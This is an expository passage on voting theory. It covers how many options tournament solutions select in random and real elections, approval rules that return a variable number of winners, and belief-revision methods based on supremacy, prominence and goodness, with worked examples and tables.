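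The uncovered set needs more options before it stops excluding any. An option fails to reach another within two steps if it loses to that option directly, which has probability 1/2, and no remaining option links the two. Each possible link is missing with probability 3/4, so with m options, the probability of failure for a given pair is 1/2 × (3/4)<sup>m − 2</sup>. Adding this up over the m(m − 1) ordered pairs shows that the probability that the uncovered set excludes anything is at most 14% with 30 options and about 0.1% with 50.

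Mark Fey proved in 2008 that the Banks set also almost always contains every option in a large random tournament. An option belongs to the Banks set if it beats every other member of some group of options that has no cycles, and no option outside the group beats all its members. In 2012 Alex Scott and Fey proved the same result for the minimal covering set, the smallest set such that every outside option is covered when compared only with the set's members. Both sets can therefore exclude options that the uncovered set includes, but they hardly ever do so in large random tournaments.

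The bipartisan set does better, containing half of the options on average, as David Fisher and Jennifer Ryan showed in 1995. Seedig gives the exact distribution. With m options, the probability that the set has k members is the number of ways to choose k options from m, divided by 2<sup>m − 1</sup>, if k is odd, and zero if k is even. With ten options, the set has five members 49% of the time and one member 2% of the time.

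The average of one half follows from a symmetry that Seedig proves. Reversing every comparison that involves a particular option moves that option into the bipartisan set if it was outside and out of the set if it was inside. The original tournament and the reversed one are equally likely, so each option has a one-half chance of belonging to the set. *On the Structure of Stable Tournament Solutions* (Brandt, Seedig and colleagues, 2020) uses this idea to show that a rule can return a smaller share on average only if it gives up stability. Roughly, a rule is stable if adding or removing options it does not choose leaves the result unchanged. A stable rule must choose a previously unchosen option when all of that option's comparisons are reversed, so it returns at least half of the options on average in random tournaments.

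Real pairwise comparisons are not coin flips, but making some options stronger than others does not by itself shrink the sets. Saile and Suksompong let each comparison have its own probability, as long as the results remain independent. Even if the stronger option has a 90% chance of winning every comparison, the top cycle and the uncovered set almost always contain every option once the number of options is large enough.

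Starting with ranked ballots does not narrow the top cycle much either. Colin Bell found in 1981 that it still tends to include every option when a large number of voters each submit a random ranking. Random rankings lack any agreement among the voters about which options are good.

### Smaller sets in more realistic votes

Brandt and Seedig (2016), in *On the Discriminative Power of Tournament Solutions*, tried to explain why these theorems seem so far from practice, where Condorcet winners are common. The rules in question all return a Condorcet winner alone when there is one. The study compared eleven rules on simulated votes and real data, and Seedig reports the details.

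Each simulated election had 51 voters and between 5 and 30 options, and the averages came from 100 runs. Eight models generated the votes. In one, called impartial culture, every ranking was equally likely. In another, voters and options were points on a plane, and voters preferred the options closer to them. Others gave voters noisy copies of one or several common rankings, or made a ranking more likely once somebody had submitted it. A uniformly random tournament served as a comparison.

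The results were much more encouraging than the theorems. In the realistic models with at least ten options, every rule except the top cycle excluded at least 75% of the options on average. This was true even under impartial culture, where voters have nothing in common. The top cycle did little better than a rule that returns the Condorcet winner if there is one and every option otherwise. The uncovered set and the Banks set returned similar numbers of options, the minimal covering set returned fewer, and the bipartisan set fewer still. The Markov set, which scores options by how long they would remain the current winner in a winner-stays-on contest, almost always returned just one option.

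Excluding 75% of twenty options still leaves five, which is a lot for a tie-breaker to choose from. These averages also combine many elections with a single winner and others with large sets, and Seedig notes that the results varied widely for this reason. A typical set in an election without a Condorcet winner could therefore be considerably larger than the average.

The results for real votes are better still. PrefLib, a public library of preference data, contained 354 suitable tournaments at the time of the study, and 345 of them (97%) had a Condorcet winner. In the other nine, the uncovered set never had more than four members, even though one of these tournaments had 242 options. PrefLib is not a representative sample of elections, so the 97% figure does not tell us how often elections in general have a Condorcet winner. But such a high share would be hard to explain if real votes resembled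 random tournaments.

Holliday and Pacuit ran similar simulations for Split Cycle, with 10,000 elections for each combination of candidate and voter numbers. Under impartial culture with 10 candidates and 5,001 voters, the rules returned more than one winner at the following rates.

| Rule | Elections with more than one winner |
|---|---|
| Top cycle | about 50% |
| Split Cycle | about 20% |
| Beat Path | about 2% |

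Holliday and Pacuit regard impartial culture as a worst case. When they instead gave voters noisy copies of one common ranking, none of the three rules returned more than one winner in any simulated election with 501 voters or more. When Split Cycle did return several winners in tests under impartial culture with five to seven candidates, it almost always returned exactly two. In each of 315 real elections from PrefLib, with between 4 and 14,081 voters, Split Cycle and Beat Path returned the same winners.

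If a set is still too large, it can be narrowed without abandoning the rule. *Refining Tournament Solutions via Margin of Victory* (2019) proposes measuring how secure each option's place is by counting how many pairwise results would have to change to remove it. In the five-option example, if a beat d instead of losing to it, a would be the Condorcet winner and b, c and d would all drop out of the uncovered set. Removing a takes at least two reversals, so this measure ranks a ahead of the others.

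The evidence is a good answer to the objection for the uncovered set, the bipartisan set and Split Cycle, but not for the top cycle, which excludes few options unless there is a Condorcet winner. The answer relies heavily on elections with a Condorcet winner, where the dispute hardly matters because all four rules return only that option. In the remaining elections, a town that needs a mayor will still have to draw lots or vote again, though under Split Cycle usually between only two candidates.

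## The view that a rule should accept every option that meets a standard, even if none does

Resolute and set-valued rules both select the best option, so they always return at least one, however poor the options are. Supporters of variable-number rules, which may accept any number of options, including all or none, hold that in many votes the voters instead want to know whether each option is good enough.

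### Judging each option by itself

Suppose a university gives an honours degree to every student who meets at least five of six criteria. If it instead gave exactly ten such degrees a year, some students who met the standard would miss out in a strong year, and some who didn't meet it would receive honours in a weak year. Choosing the number more carefully would not help much because, as Faliszewski, Slinko and Talmon point out in *Multiwinner Rules with Variable Number of Winners*, nobody can know in advance how many candidates are worthy.

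In the writers' vote for the Baseball Hall of Fame, a player must be named on at least 75% of ballots to be elected. If the writers had instead had to fill exactly three places in 2026, they would have admitted Chase Utley, whom 59% had named, and if they had had only one place, they would have turned away Andruw Jones, whom 78% had named. In 2021 no player reached 75%, so filling any fixed number of places would have meant admitting someone below the standard.

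In the most persuasive example from Faliszewski and colleagues, a clinic uses several simple signs to decide who needs a thorough examination for a disease. Each sign works like a voter that approves the patients who show it. Everyone at risk should get the examination, however many people that is, and one patient's place should not depend on the health of the others. With a fixed number of places, a patient could lose an examination because a sicker patient arrived. A clinic may have only so many appointments, but then it is rationing care, and the patients it turns away may still be at risk.

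In 1789, four years after publishing his work on majority cycles, Condorcet wrote that making certain the winners are "worthy of holding office" usually matters more than a slim chance of picking the best person. Camps, Mora and Saumell (2014), in *Choosing by means of approval-preferential voting. The path-revised approval choice*, explain that he measured how sure a group was of a statement by how many voters supported it. In one of his examples, nine voters consider a long list of candidates. Five rank *a* first and *c* second, four rank *b* first and *c* second, and all nine consider *c* worthy. Candidate *a* is the Condorcet winner, by five votes to four, but if the four think *a* unworthy, *c* may well be the better choice. Camps and colleagues cite the 1789 remark as a precedent for their notion of goodness, under which an option can be a right choice without beating the others.

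The remark supports only half of the case for variable-number rules, since Condorcet was still trying to fill an office. In the method he proposed in 1788, each voter listed a fixed number of candidates, and the candidate on the most lists won if a majority of voters had listed them. If nobody had a majority, the office stayed unfilled for the time being, and the voters added names to their lists and tried again.

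When the Swiss government responds to a popular initiative with a counter-proposal, voters say whether they approve of each proposal and which of the two they prefer. The preference counts only if both proposals receive more approvals than disapprovals. Camps and colleagues give an example with 100 voters, in which 60 approve of a and only 35 approve of b, yet 75 prefer b to a. This is possible because 40 voters dislike both proposals but dislike a more. The Swiss procedure adopts a, although a large majority prefers b.

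Accepting every candidate who meets a standard is a poor way to choose representatives. In an example from *Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences*, 66 of 100 voters approve of a, b and c, 33 approve only of d, and one approves only of e. A rule that accepts every candidate approved by more than half the voters returns a, b and c, none of whom the other 34 voters approve of. Those voters have no real complaint if the winners are receiving medals, but if the winners will sit on a council, about a third of the electorate is unrepresented.

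### Five rules for the same ballots

In *Approval elections with a variable number of winners* (2016), Kilgour describes elections of this kind as ones in which the voters determine both how many candidates win and which ones. Approval ballots suit these elections because voters can mark every candidate they consider good enough. The difficulty is deciding how much support a candidate needs to win. Five rules give five different answers for the election described earlier, in which ten voters gave eight candidates 10, 10, 9, 8, 6, 3, 3 and 0 approvals.

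Approval voting with all co-winners kept accepts every candidate with the highest score, here the two with 10.

The quota rule described earlier, which uses a fixed threshold, accepts five candidates if the quota is more than half the votes. Under the Hall of Fame's 75% quota, a candidate would need eight votes, and four candidates would win.

The mean rule accepts every candidate with an above-average score. The eight scores add up to 49, so the average is 6.125. Four candidates are above it, and the one with six approvals is just below it. Conal Duddy, Ashley Piggins and William Zwicker introduced this rule. According to Lackner and Maly, the three concluded that it is the best rule for dividing options into two groups of similar members, as when a school separates beginners in a language from advanced students.

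First Majority accepts candidates in order, from most approvals to fewest, until those accepted have more than half of all the approvals cast. With 49 approvals cast, they need at least 25. The first two candidates have 20 between them and the first three have 29, so three win. Any candidates tied with the last one accepted also win.

Next-k also starts from the top, but stops at the first candidate whose score is greater than the next k scores combined. Brams and Kilgour (2012), in *Narrowing the field in elections*, proposed the version with k = 2 so that the distribution of votes, rather than a fixed percentage, would determine how many candidates go forward. In the example, 10 is less than 10 + 9, the second 10 is less than 9 + 8, 9 is less than 8 + 6, and 8 is less than 6 + 3. The next two comparisons are ties, 6 against 3 + 3 and 3 against 3 + 0, so the rule continues. It stops at the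 seventh candidate, whose 3 approvals exceed the 0 that remain. Seven candidates win, including two whom most voters did not approve of. If one more voter had approved of the fifth candidate, the rule would have stopped there, because 7 is more than 3 + 3, and the sixth and seventh would have lost.

The right-hand column of this table shows the results of the same rules for a weaker field, also with ten voters, in which no candidate has more than four approvals.

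| Rule | Winners with scores 10, 10, 9, 8, 6, 3, 3, 0 | Winners with scores 4, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval voting | 2 | 2 |
| More than half | 5 | 0 |
| Mean | 4 | 4 |
| First Majority | 3 | 2 |
| Next-2 | 7 | 4 |

Only the threshold rule rejects every candidate in the weaker field. The other four compare the candidates with one another, so they return winners even when most voters reject every candidate. The number of winners can vary under all five rules, but only the threshold rule fully fits the view that each option should be judged by a standard.

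### Treating equal scores equally

Lackner and Maly propose four conditions that any rule for drawing up a shortlist should meet. The rule must treat all voters equally (anonymity) and all candidates equally (neutrality). The third condition, which they call efficiency, is that no winner may have fewer approvals than a loser. The fourth, introduced earlier, is that candidates with equal scores must all win or all lose.

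The last two conditions only let a rule choose a cutoff in the list of candidates ranked by score. Eight candidates can form 256 sets, but in the ten-voter election only seven are allowed: the top two, three, four, five or seven candidates, all eight, or none. A rule cannot accept exactly one or exactly six, because that would separate candidates with equal scores.

Lackner and Maly then show which further conditions determine the line between accepted and rejected candidates. If a rule must also return at least one winner, approval voting gives the shortest possible list. Efficiency requires any rule that accepts a candidate to accept one with the top score, and the rule must then accept every other candidate with that score. Every other rule that meets the conditions therefore accepts at least the same candidates.

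Fixed thresholds follow from a condition called independence, which requires a candidate's result to depend only on which voters approve of that candidate. Suppose a rule accepts a candidate with six approvals in one ten-voter election. Independence means that the candidate still wins with the same six supporters in any other ten-voter election. Anonymity means that it does not matter who the six are, and neutrality means that it does not matter who the candidate is. Efficiency then implies that a candidate with seven or more approvals must also win. The rule therefore has a lowest winning score, which makes it a threshold rule. This theorem is the best formal argument for thresholds in awarding honours, because the clinic's patients and the Hall of Fame's players could reasonably demand independence.

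Requiring equal treatment only for equal scores may still seem too weak. If one candidate has 60 approvals from 100 voters and another has 59, the difference is almost no evidence of which is better. Lackner and Maly consider a stricter condition, that any two candidates whose scores differ by less than some number k must both win or both lose. Their First k-Gap rule meets it by electing candidates in order of score until the first drop of at least k. In the ten-voter election, a k of 2 gives four winners, because the first such drop is from 8 to 6. A k of 3 gives five. With a k of 4, no drop is large enough, so all eight candidates win, including the one with no approvals.

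Any rule that must treat candidates alike when their scores differ by one can produce this last result. Suppose seven voters give eight candidates 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 approvals. The rule must treat the first candidate like the second, the second like the third, and so on to the end, so it must either accept a candidate nobody wants or reject one everybody wants. Lackner and Maly prove that a rule can always avoid this only if there are more than (k − 1) × (m − 1) voters, where m is the number of candidates. With eight candidates and k = 2, that means at least eight voters.

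### Accepting nearly everyone or nearly no one

*The Complexity of Multiwinner Voting Rules with Variable Number of Winners* (Faliszewski, Slinko and Talmon, 2018), an earlier version of their study, measured how many winners such rules return. It simulated 10,000 elections with 20 candidates and 20 voters, in which each voter approved of each candidate independently with probability one half, and then repeated the simulation with 100 voters.

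| Rule | Average winners, 20 voters | Average winners, 100 voters |
|---|---|---|
| At least two thirds | 1.02 | 0.01 |
| Approval voting | 1.52 | 1.20 |
| More than half | 8.25 | 9.19 |
| First Majority | 9.51 | 9.50 |

No candidate ever won the approval of all 20 voters, so a rule requiring unanimity would have returned nobody every time. The chance that any candidate wins unanimous approval in a given election is only 20 in 2<sup>20</sup>, or about one in 52,000.

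The two-thirds rule accepted about one candidate per election with 20 voters and about one per hundred elections with 100 voters, although voters approved candidates just as readily. This is because a candidate's share of approvals varies less from election to election as the electorate grows. If every voter has a 40% chance of approving each candidate, the standard deviation of a candidate's share is about 11 percentage points with 20 voters, 5 with 100 and 1.5 with 1,000. A candidate will often land 10 points above the expected share by luck in a small electorate, but almost never in a large one. The binomial distribution gives the average number of winners out of 20 candidates when a candidate needs more than half the votes.

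| Chance that a voter approves of a candidate | 20 voters | 100 voters | 1,000 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2.6 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| 50% | 8.2 | 9.2 | 9.7 |
| 60% | 15.1 | 19.5 | 20.0 |

With 1,000 voters, the majority rule goes from accepting nobody to accepting everybody when the approval rate rises from 40% to 60%. With 20 voters, Faliszewski and colleagues found that it accepted almost none of the candidates at a rate of 30% and almost all of them at 70%. They conclude that the rule is suitable only for very specific purposes, such as electing players to the Hall of Fame.

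That conclusion is right for someone who needs a list of manageable length, but the swing is much less worrying for someone who wants to apply a standard. The candidates in these simulations are all equally popular, so it is correct to accept all of them if they meet the standard and none if they fall short. When candidates differ in popularity, a larger electorate more reliably separates those above the threshold from those below it. First Majority returns a steady nine or ten winners only because it doesn't apply the standard. It accepts about half of the candidates whether voters like nearly all of them or hardly any.

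### Does the shortlist include the best candidate?

Shortlists can also be tested on whether they are short but still include the candidate who ought to win in the end. Lackner and Maly simulated elections with 100 voters and 30 candidates. They drew each candidate's quality, between 0 and 1, from a bell curve centred on 0.75, and each voter approved of a candidate with a probability equal to that quality. In one series of tests, they added noise that pulled every probability towards one half until voters could no longer tell good candidates from bad. In another, a growing share of voters were biased against about half the candidates, always including the best one, and approved of them only half as often as unbiased voters did. Lackner and Maly ran 1,000 elections at each level of noise or bias.

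Approval voting gave very short lists, usually with one name, but often missed the best candidate once there was much noise. The majority rule kept the best candidate on the list until the noise was severe, but about 26 of the 30 candidates had a quality above one half, so the rule started out by accepting most of the field. Its lists also became shorter as the noise increased, when a careful employer would want to interview more people. A rule that took the top four, and more only if there was a tie for fourth place, found the best candidate much more often than approval voting did, but its lists were about three names longer.

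First k-Gap, with k set at 5, was the only rule whose lists grew substantially as the noise increased. When voters cannot tell the candidates apart, the scores bunch together and large drops between them become rare, so the rule goes further down the ranking before it stops. No rule lengthened its lists in response to bias, and the best approach in that case was to take a fixed number of candidates from the top, ignoring the differences in their scores. This gave good candidates with unfairly low scores some chance of a place.

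Lackner and Maly also used real ballots from the Hugo Awards, annual prizes for science fiction. Voters nominate up to five works or people in each category. The organisers then draw up a shortlist, usually of six, from which a larger electorate picks the winner. The data cover 78 of these elections from 2018 to 2021. In the table, a "30% gap" means a drop in approvals of at least 30% of the number of voters.

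| Rule | Average length of list | Lists that include the eventual winner |
|---|---|---|
| Top seven, more if tied | 7.21 | 78 of 78 |
| The same, but stop early at a 30% gap | 7.05 | 78 of 78 |
| Top six, more if tied | 6.09 | 77 of 78 |
| The same, but stop early at a 30% gap | 5.96 | 77 of 78 |

Stopping at a large gap never excluded an eventual winner, but it removed only about twelve names from 78 lists. Lackner and Maly found the 30% figure by trying many values on the same elections, so it might do slightly worse on new ones. They acknowledge that the test also favours lists of six or seven, because only nominees on the official shortlist could win, and every winner was among the seven nominees with the most approvals. We cannot tell whether the second electorate would have chosen the nominee in tenth place if given the chance.

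The same data show that the familiar 50% threshold can fail badly. Each voter could name only five nominees from a large field, so few nominees came near 50%. One rule in the study credits a candidate only for support beyond half the voters, and it mostly returned empty lists, which did not mean that the nominees were bad.

### From the tie-break to the cut-off

Supporters of variable-number rules claim that they avoid arbitrary decisions. This is true of ties, which nobody has to break.

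But every rule needs a cutoff, and the ballots alone do not determine where it should be. In the ten-voter election, the candidate with six approvals wins under two of the five rules and loses under the other three, though all five are reasonable. If the Hall of Fame receives 425 ballots, a player named on 319 of them is elected and one named on 318 is not. First k-Gap treats such near-equals alike, but somebody has to choose k. For an electorate of 100, Lackner and Maly calculate that k must be at least 12 to keep the chance of separating two equally good candidates below about one in ten. If we accept a chance of one in two, 5 is enough.

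An arbitrary cut-off is easier to defend than an arbitrary tie-break. The organisers can announce it before anyone votes, it applies to every candidate in the same way, and a candidate who narrowly misses it has less support than one who narrowly passes. But a cut-off matters in every election, while a tie-break is rarely needed in a large electorate.

There can also be good reasons for putting the cut-off roughly where it is. Kilgour shows how a threshold of one half arises from scoring sets of candidates. If a set's score is the total number of approvals for its members, adding any candidate with at least one approval raises the score, so the set of all candidates always wins. He corrects this by subtracting disapprovals. With n voters, a candidate with s approvals then adds s − (n − s) = 2s − n, which is positive only if s is more than half of n. Faliszewski and colleagues note that if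 each disapproval counts double, the threshold becomes two thirds. If a disapproval counts w times as much as an approval, the threshold is w/(1 + w), so the Hall of Fame's 75% corresponds to a w of 3.

This gives an organisation something definite to argue about. A clinic that would much rather examine a healthy patient than miss a sick one should choose a small w and a low threshold. A hall of fame that cannot easily remove a member should choose a large w. An organisation can use this reasoning to justify 75% over 50%, but not over 74%. The reasoning assumes that a voter who leaves a name unmarked disapproves of that candidate. Faliszewski and colleagues point out that the voter may know too little about the candidate. A baseball writer who has used all ten votes may also have wanted to mark an eleventh name.

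Letting the votes set the cut-off, as Brams and Kilgour prefer, avoids picking a percentage, but then a candidate's result depends on who else is standing. Under the mean rule, the candidate with six approvals loses because the average is 6.125. If a ninth candidate stands and gets no approvals, the average falls to 5.44 and the same six approvals are enough. First Majority has a similar weakness. With scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0 it accepts two candidates, but if the third withdraws, the first has more than half of the remaining approvals and the second loses. For this reason Lackner and Maly recommend a fixed threshold when each candidate should be judged separately. For award shortlists, where the length of the list matters more, they recommend aiming for a set number of names and exceeding it only for ties.

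## How logical constraints can accept one option, several or none

Camps and colleagues argue that a group should first say what makes an option a right choice, rather than fix the number of winners or a threshold in advance. A right choice might be an option that the group prefers to all the others, one that stands out in some weaker way, or simply a good one. Each meaning comes with logical constraints, which together with the ballots determine how many options the group accepts.

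### Revising beliefs until they fit together

*A general method for deciding about logically constrained issues* (Camps, Mora and Saumell, 2010) starts from a paradox about juries that Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described around 1990. Suppose a defendant is guilty of theft if and only if he took some money and knew it was not his. One of three jurors believes only that he took it, another believes only that he knew, and the third believes both. Two of the three believe he took it, two believe he knew, and two believe he is not guilty. Each juror is consistent, but the majority opinions contradict one another, much as transitive individual rankings can produce a majority cycle.

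To apply the method, a group lists the statements at issue and counts the voters who support each one. This count is the statement's initial degree of belief. The group counts support for its negation separately, because some voters may leave a question blank.

The constraints that link the statements make up the doctrine. Each takes the form of a clause, which says that at least one of several statements is true. The jury's doctrine has three clauses:

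- he did not take the money, or he did not know, or he is guilty;
- he took the money, or he is not guilty;
- he knew, or he is not guilty.

If all but one of the statements in a clause are false, the remaining one must be true, so a clause can support several inferences. From the first clause, we can infer that if he took the money and knew, he is guilty. We can also infer that if he took the money and is not guilty, he did not know.

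For these inferences, we use the old principle that we should believe a conclusion at least as much as its weakest premise. We write v(p) for the belief in a statement p. For each clause that contains p, we take the negations of the other statements in the clause and find the smallest belief among them. The revised belief in p is the largest of v(p) and these minimums. We revise our beliefs in all the statements and their negations this way, then repeat with the new values until nothing changes. The process must end, because beliefs never fall and every new value is one of the original counts.

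In an example adapted from Camps and colleagues, 100 people judge the theft case. Thirty believe that the defendant took the money and knew, 40 believe only that he took it, 25 believe only that he knew, and 5 believe neither.

| Statement | For, at first | Against, at first | For, revised | Against, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He took the money | 70 | 30 | 70 | 55 |
| He knew it was not his | 55 | 45 | 55 | 70 |
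| He is guilty | 30 | 70 | 55 | 70 |

Belief in guilt rises from 30 to 55, because 70 people believe he took the money and 55 believe he knew. Belief that he did not know rises from 45 to 70, because 70 believe he took the money and 70 believe he is not guilty. A second round changes nothing.

The acceptability of a statement is the revised belief in it minus the revised belief in its negation. The group accepts the statement if this number is positive, rejects it if negative, and leaves it undecided if zero. Here the acceptabilities are +15, −15 and −15, so the group concludes that he took the money, did not know it was not his, and is not guilty. This overturns the 55 to 45 majority for "he knew", which was the narrowest of the three majorities.

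A group can also set a margin and leave a statement undecided unless its acceptability exceeds that margin in either direction. Camps and colleagues compare a margin of zero to the "balance of probabilities" in civil cases, and a margin of nearly the whole jury to proof "beyond a reasonable doubt".

They prove that the decisions always respect the doctrine, meaning that if the method rejects every statement in a clause but one, it accepts the remaining one. The method also keeps the original majority decisions if these settle every issue consistently, and more support for a statement never lowers its acceptability. The drawbacks are that the verdict on one statement can depend on votes about another, and that ties become more common. In the three-person jury, all the revised beliefs equal 2, so the method decides nothing.

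The choice of clauses matters because two logically equivalent lists can pass on belief differently. Camps and colleagues therefore use every clause that follows from the doctrine and cannot be shortened, although fewer clauses often give the same result.

When the doctrine requires the group's preferences to form a transitive ranking, the method essentially reproduces Beat Path, which likewise measures a chain of pairwise wins by its weakest link. But choosing an option doesn't require a complete ranking, and the next three doctrines don't impose one.

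### Supremacy

An option is supreme if the group prefers it to every other option. The doctrine consists of three constraints:

- if the group prefers x to every other option, x is supreme;
- if x is supreme, the group prefers x to each other option;
- at least one option is supreme.

The third constraint requires that a supreme option exist, and the second implies that there is only one. If x and y were both supreme, the group would prefer x to y and also y to x, and the doctrine treats each preference as the negation of the other. The supremacy doctrine therefore allows exactly one right choice, although the method can fail to determine which option it is when votes are tied.

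In the fifteen-voter election, 10 voters prefer a to b, 11 prefer b to c, and 9 prefer c to a. Suppose we use only these pairwise counts and start with no belief for or against any option's supremacy. An option is not supreme if the group prefers some rival to it. Nine voters prefer c to a and 5 prefer b to a, so the belief that a is not supreme rises to 9, the larger count. The corresponding beliefs for b and c rise to 10 and 11. In the next round, the existence clause implies that a is supreme if neither b nor c is. The belief that a is supreme therefore rises to 10, the weaker of the beliefs in those two premises.

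| Option | Supreme | Not supreme | Acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 9 | +1 |
| b | 9 | 10 | −1 |
| c | 9 | 11 | −2 |

The method accepts a and rejects the other two options. A third round of revision also changes the preferences. If a is supreme, it must be preferred to c, so belief in "the group prefers a to c" rises from 6 to 10. This exceeds the 9 voters on the other side and removes the cycle.

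When supremacy uses only pairwise counts and every voter's ranking is complete, it gives the same result as the minimax rule described earlier, so it elects the Condorcet winner if there is one.

But ranked ballots seem to contain more direct evidence about supremacy, because a voter presumably considers only their first-ranked option supreme. We can test the effect of adding counts of how many voters do and do not rank each option first, using the 21-voter election described earlier. In that election, 8 voters rank A first, 7 rank B first and 6 rank C first. C is the Condorcet winner, and the 13 voters who rank B or C first all rank A last.

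| Candidate | Acceptability from pairwise counts | Acceptability with first places added |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 − 13 = −3 | 14 − 13 = +1 |
| B | 10 − 11 = −1 | 13 − 14 = −1 |
| C | 11 − 10 = +1 | 13 − 15 = −2 |
| D | 10 − 21 = −11 | 13 − 21 = −8 |

The additional evidence changes the winner from C to A, the Condorcet loser. Of the 21 voters, 14 don't rank B first, 15 don't rank C first, and none ranks D first. If none of those three is supreme, A must be, and that conclusion has a belief of 14, the same as its weakest premise. Six of the 14 voters who count against B rank C first and A last, but their votes still count as evidence for A.

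In general, adding voters' first places turns supremacy into plurality rule. Camps, Mora and Saumell (2011), in *Choosing and ranking. Let's be logical about it*, call this "quite embarrassing", because better information has turned a method that elects Condorcet winners into one that can elect an option most voters rank last. They attribute this to the way supremacy contrasts the best option with every option that is not best. A voter who ranks an option second counts against it as much as one who ranks it last, although the familiar complaint about plurality concerns options that are best for some voters and worst for most.

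That diagnosis seems right, but the episode is also awkward for the wider position. The winner changed even though the notion of a right choice and the ballots stayed the same. A group that has agreed on a doctrine must also agree on which ballot marks count as evidence for which statements.

### Prominence

Prominence replaces the contrast between best and not best with one between best and worst. It has only two constraints:

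- if the group prefers x to every other option, x is prominent;
- if the group prefers every other option to x, x is not prominent.

Under the doctrine, an option ranked between first and last may or may not be prominent. For example, if the group's preferences form the ranking a, b, c, then a must be prominent, c cannot be, and b can be either.

To conclude that x is prominent, we need the premise that the group prefers x to each rival. The belief that x is prominent is therefore the least support x has against any rival. Likewise, the belief that x is not prominent is the least support any rival has against x. The acceptability of x is the first belief minus the second. One round of revision is enough, and it doesn't change the preferences.

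In the fifteen-voter election this gives the following results.

| Option | Least support for it | Least support against it | Acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 6, over c | 5, for b | +1 |
| b | 5, over a | 4, for c | +1 |
| c | 4, over b | 6, for a | −2 |

So the method accepts both a and b and rejects c. A majority prefers c to a, but neither constraint rules out accepting a and rejecting c.

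These three numbers are closely related to the Borda scores of 16, 16 and 13 calculated earlier. Six voters prefer option a to c and 10 prefer it to b, so its Borda score is 6 + 10 = 16. Its least opposition is 15 − 10 = 5, so its acceptability is 6 − 5 = 1, which is also its Borda score minus the 15 voters. With three options and complete rankings, an option's acceptability always equals its Borda score minus the number of voters, so prominence accepts exactly the options with an above-average Borda score. Camps and colleagues say that their approach leaves out the Borda count, and the match does fail with four or more options.

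Prominence also avoids this problem. Starting with first places as evidence that an option is prominent, and last places as evidence that it is not, would change nothing, because anyone who ranks x first also prefers it to each rival. The number of first places therefore cannot exceed the least support x has against any rival, and the same reasoning applies to last places. In the 21-voter election, A has an acceptability of 8 − 13 = −5, so the method rejects it.

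A Condorcet winner always has a positive acceptability, since more than half the voters support it against each rival and fewer than half support any rival against it. But its acceptability need not be the highest. In the 21-voter election, C is the Condorcet winner and scores 11 − 7 = +4, while B scores 10 − 0 = +10. B scores higher because no voter prefers D to B, which gives the argument that B loses to everyone a value of 0. Acceptability measures how clearly an option counts as prominent, so a group that treats it as a measure of merit may fail to choose the Condorcet winner.

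The constraints allow several prominent options or none. If the group prefers a to b, b to c, and c to a, then no option is above all the others or below all of them, so neither constraint applies. It is therefore consistent to declare all three options prominent or to declare none of them prominent.

The method nevertheless cannot reject every option. Suppose the smallest pairwise count is the support for x over y. No rival of y has less support against y than x has, so the belief that y is not prominent equals this smallest count. The belief that y is prominent is also a pairwise count, so it is at least as large. The acceptability of y is therefore zero or more, and the method does not reject y. The same argument shows that x cannot have a positive acceptability, so the method cannot accept every option either. In the fifteen-voter election, the smallest count is the 4 voters who prefer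 c to b, so the method does not reject b or accept c.

With three options and complete rankings, prominence accepts no option only when all three are undecided. The acceptabilities add up to zero, because the average Borda score equals the number of voters, so if none is positive, all are zero. In the even three-way cycle, for example, each option has a least support of 1 and a least opposition of 1, so all three are undecided.

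With four options, the method can reject one without accepting any. Camps and colleagues give an example with nine voters in which a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a, each by 6 votes to 3, and all three beat d by 5 to 4. The acceptabilities of a, b and c are 3 − 3 = 0, while that of d is 4 − 5 = −1. The group can therefore rule out d, which minimax would elect.

An undecided result means only that the arguments for and against prominence are equally strong. It differs from a Hall of Fame election in which voters reject every player, because prominence depends entirely on comparisons among the options, and comparisons can't show that every option is poor.

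### Goodness

An option that beats every other may still be only the least bad. Goodness, unlike the other two notions, applies to an option by itself. Its only constraint is that if x is good and y is bad, the group prefers x to y. So anything the group prefers to a good option is also good, and anything it ranks below a bad option is also bad.

The constraint applies only when some options are good and others bad, so it rules out nothing when all are good or all are bad. The goodness doctrine can therefore reject every option. When the ballots contain only approvals and disapprovals, the revision does not change the counts, and the method accepts each option that more voters approve than disapprove. If every voter judges every option, this is the threshold rule that accepts any option approved by more than half of the voters.

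Preferences can change the result. Take an election in which 26 voters rank three options and mark the ones they approve of.

| Voters | Ranking, best to worst | Approve of |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | a, b, c | a, b and c |
| 4 | b, a, c | a, b and c |
| 8 | b, a, c | b only |
| 9 | c, a, b | c only |

Among 26 voters, majorities prefer a to b by 14 to 12, a to c by 17 to 9, and b to c by 17 to 9. The majority ranking is therefore a, b, c, with no cycle, and a is the Condorcet winner. But 17 voters disapprove of a, while majorities approve of b and c. These majority opinions are inconsistent, because a group that prefers a to c and approves of c must also approve of a.

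| Option | Good, at first | Bad, at first | Good, revised | Bad, revised | Acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 9 | 17 | 17 | 17 | 0 |
| b | 17 | 9 | 17 | 14 | +3 |
| c | 18 | 8 | 18 | 17 | +1 |

The belief that a is good rises from 9 to 17, because 17 voters prefer a to c and 18 consider c good. The belief that b is bad rises to 14, because 17 voters consider a bad and 14 prefer a to b. The belief that c is bad rises to 17, because 17 voters prefer a to c. The method accepts b and c and leaves a undecided. Option c has the most approvals, but b has the higher acceptability because fewer voters rank it below the unpopular a.

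The next table shows the acceptability of each option under the different doctrines, all calculated from these 26 ballots.

| Option | Supremacy, pairwise counts | Supremacy, first places added | Prominence | Goodness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | +2 | −7 | +5 | 0 |
| b | −2 | +3 | +3 | +3 |
| c | −5 | −3 | −8 | +1 |

Supremacy accepts one option, but which one depends on the starting evidence. Prominence accepts a and b, and goodness accepts b and c. If the 26 voters are choosing which of three proposed parks to build, and are happy to build more than one, their approvals are a good reason to build b and c. If they are filling an office that cannot stay empty, the fact that 17 of them prefer a to c matters much more.

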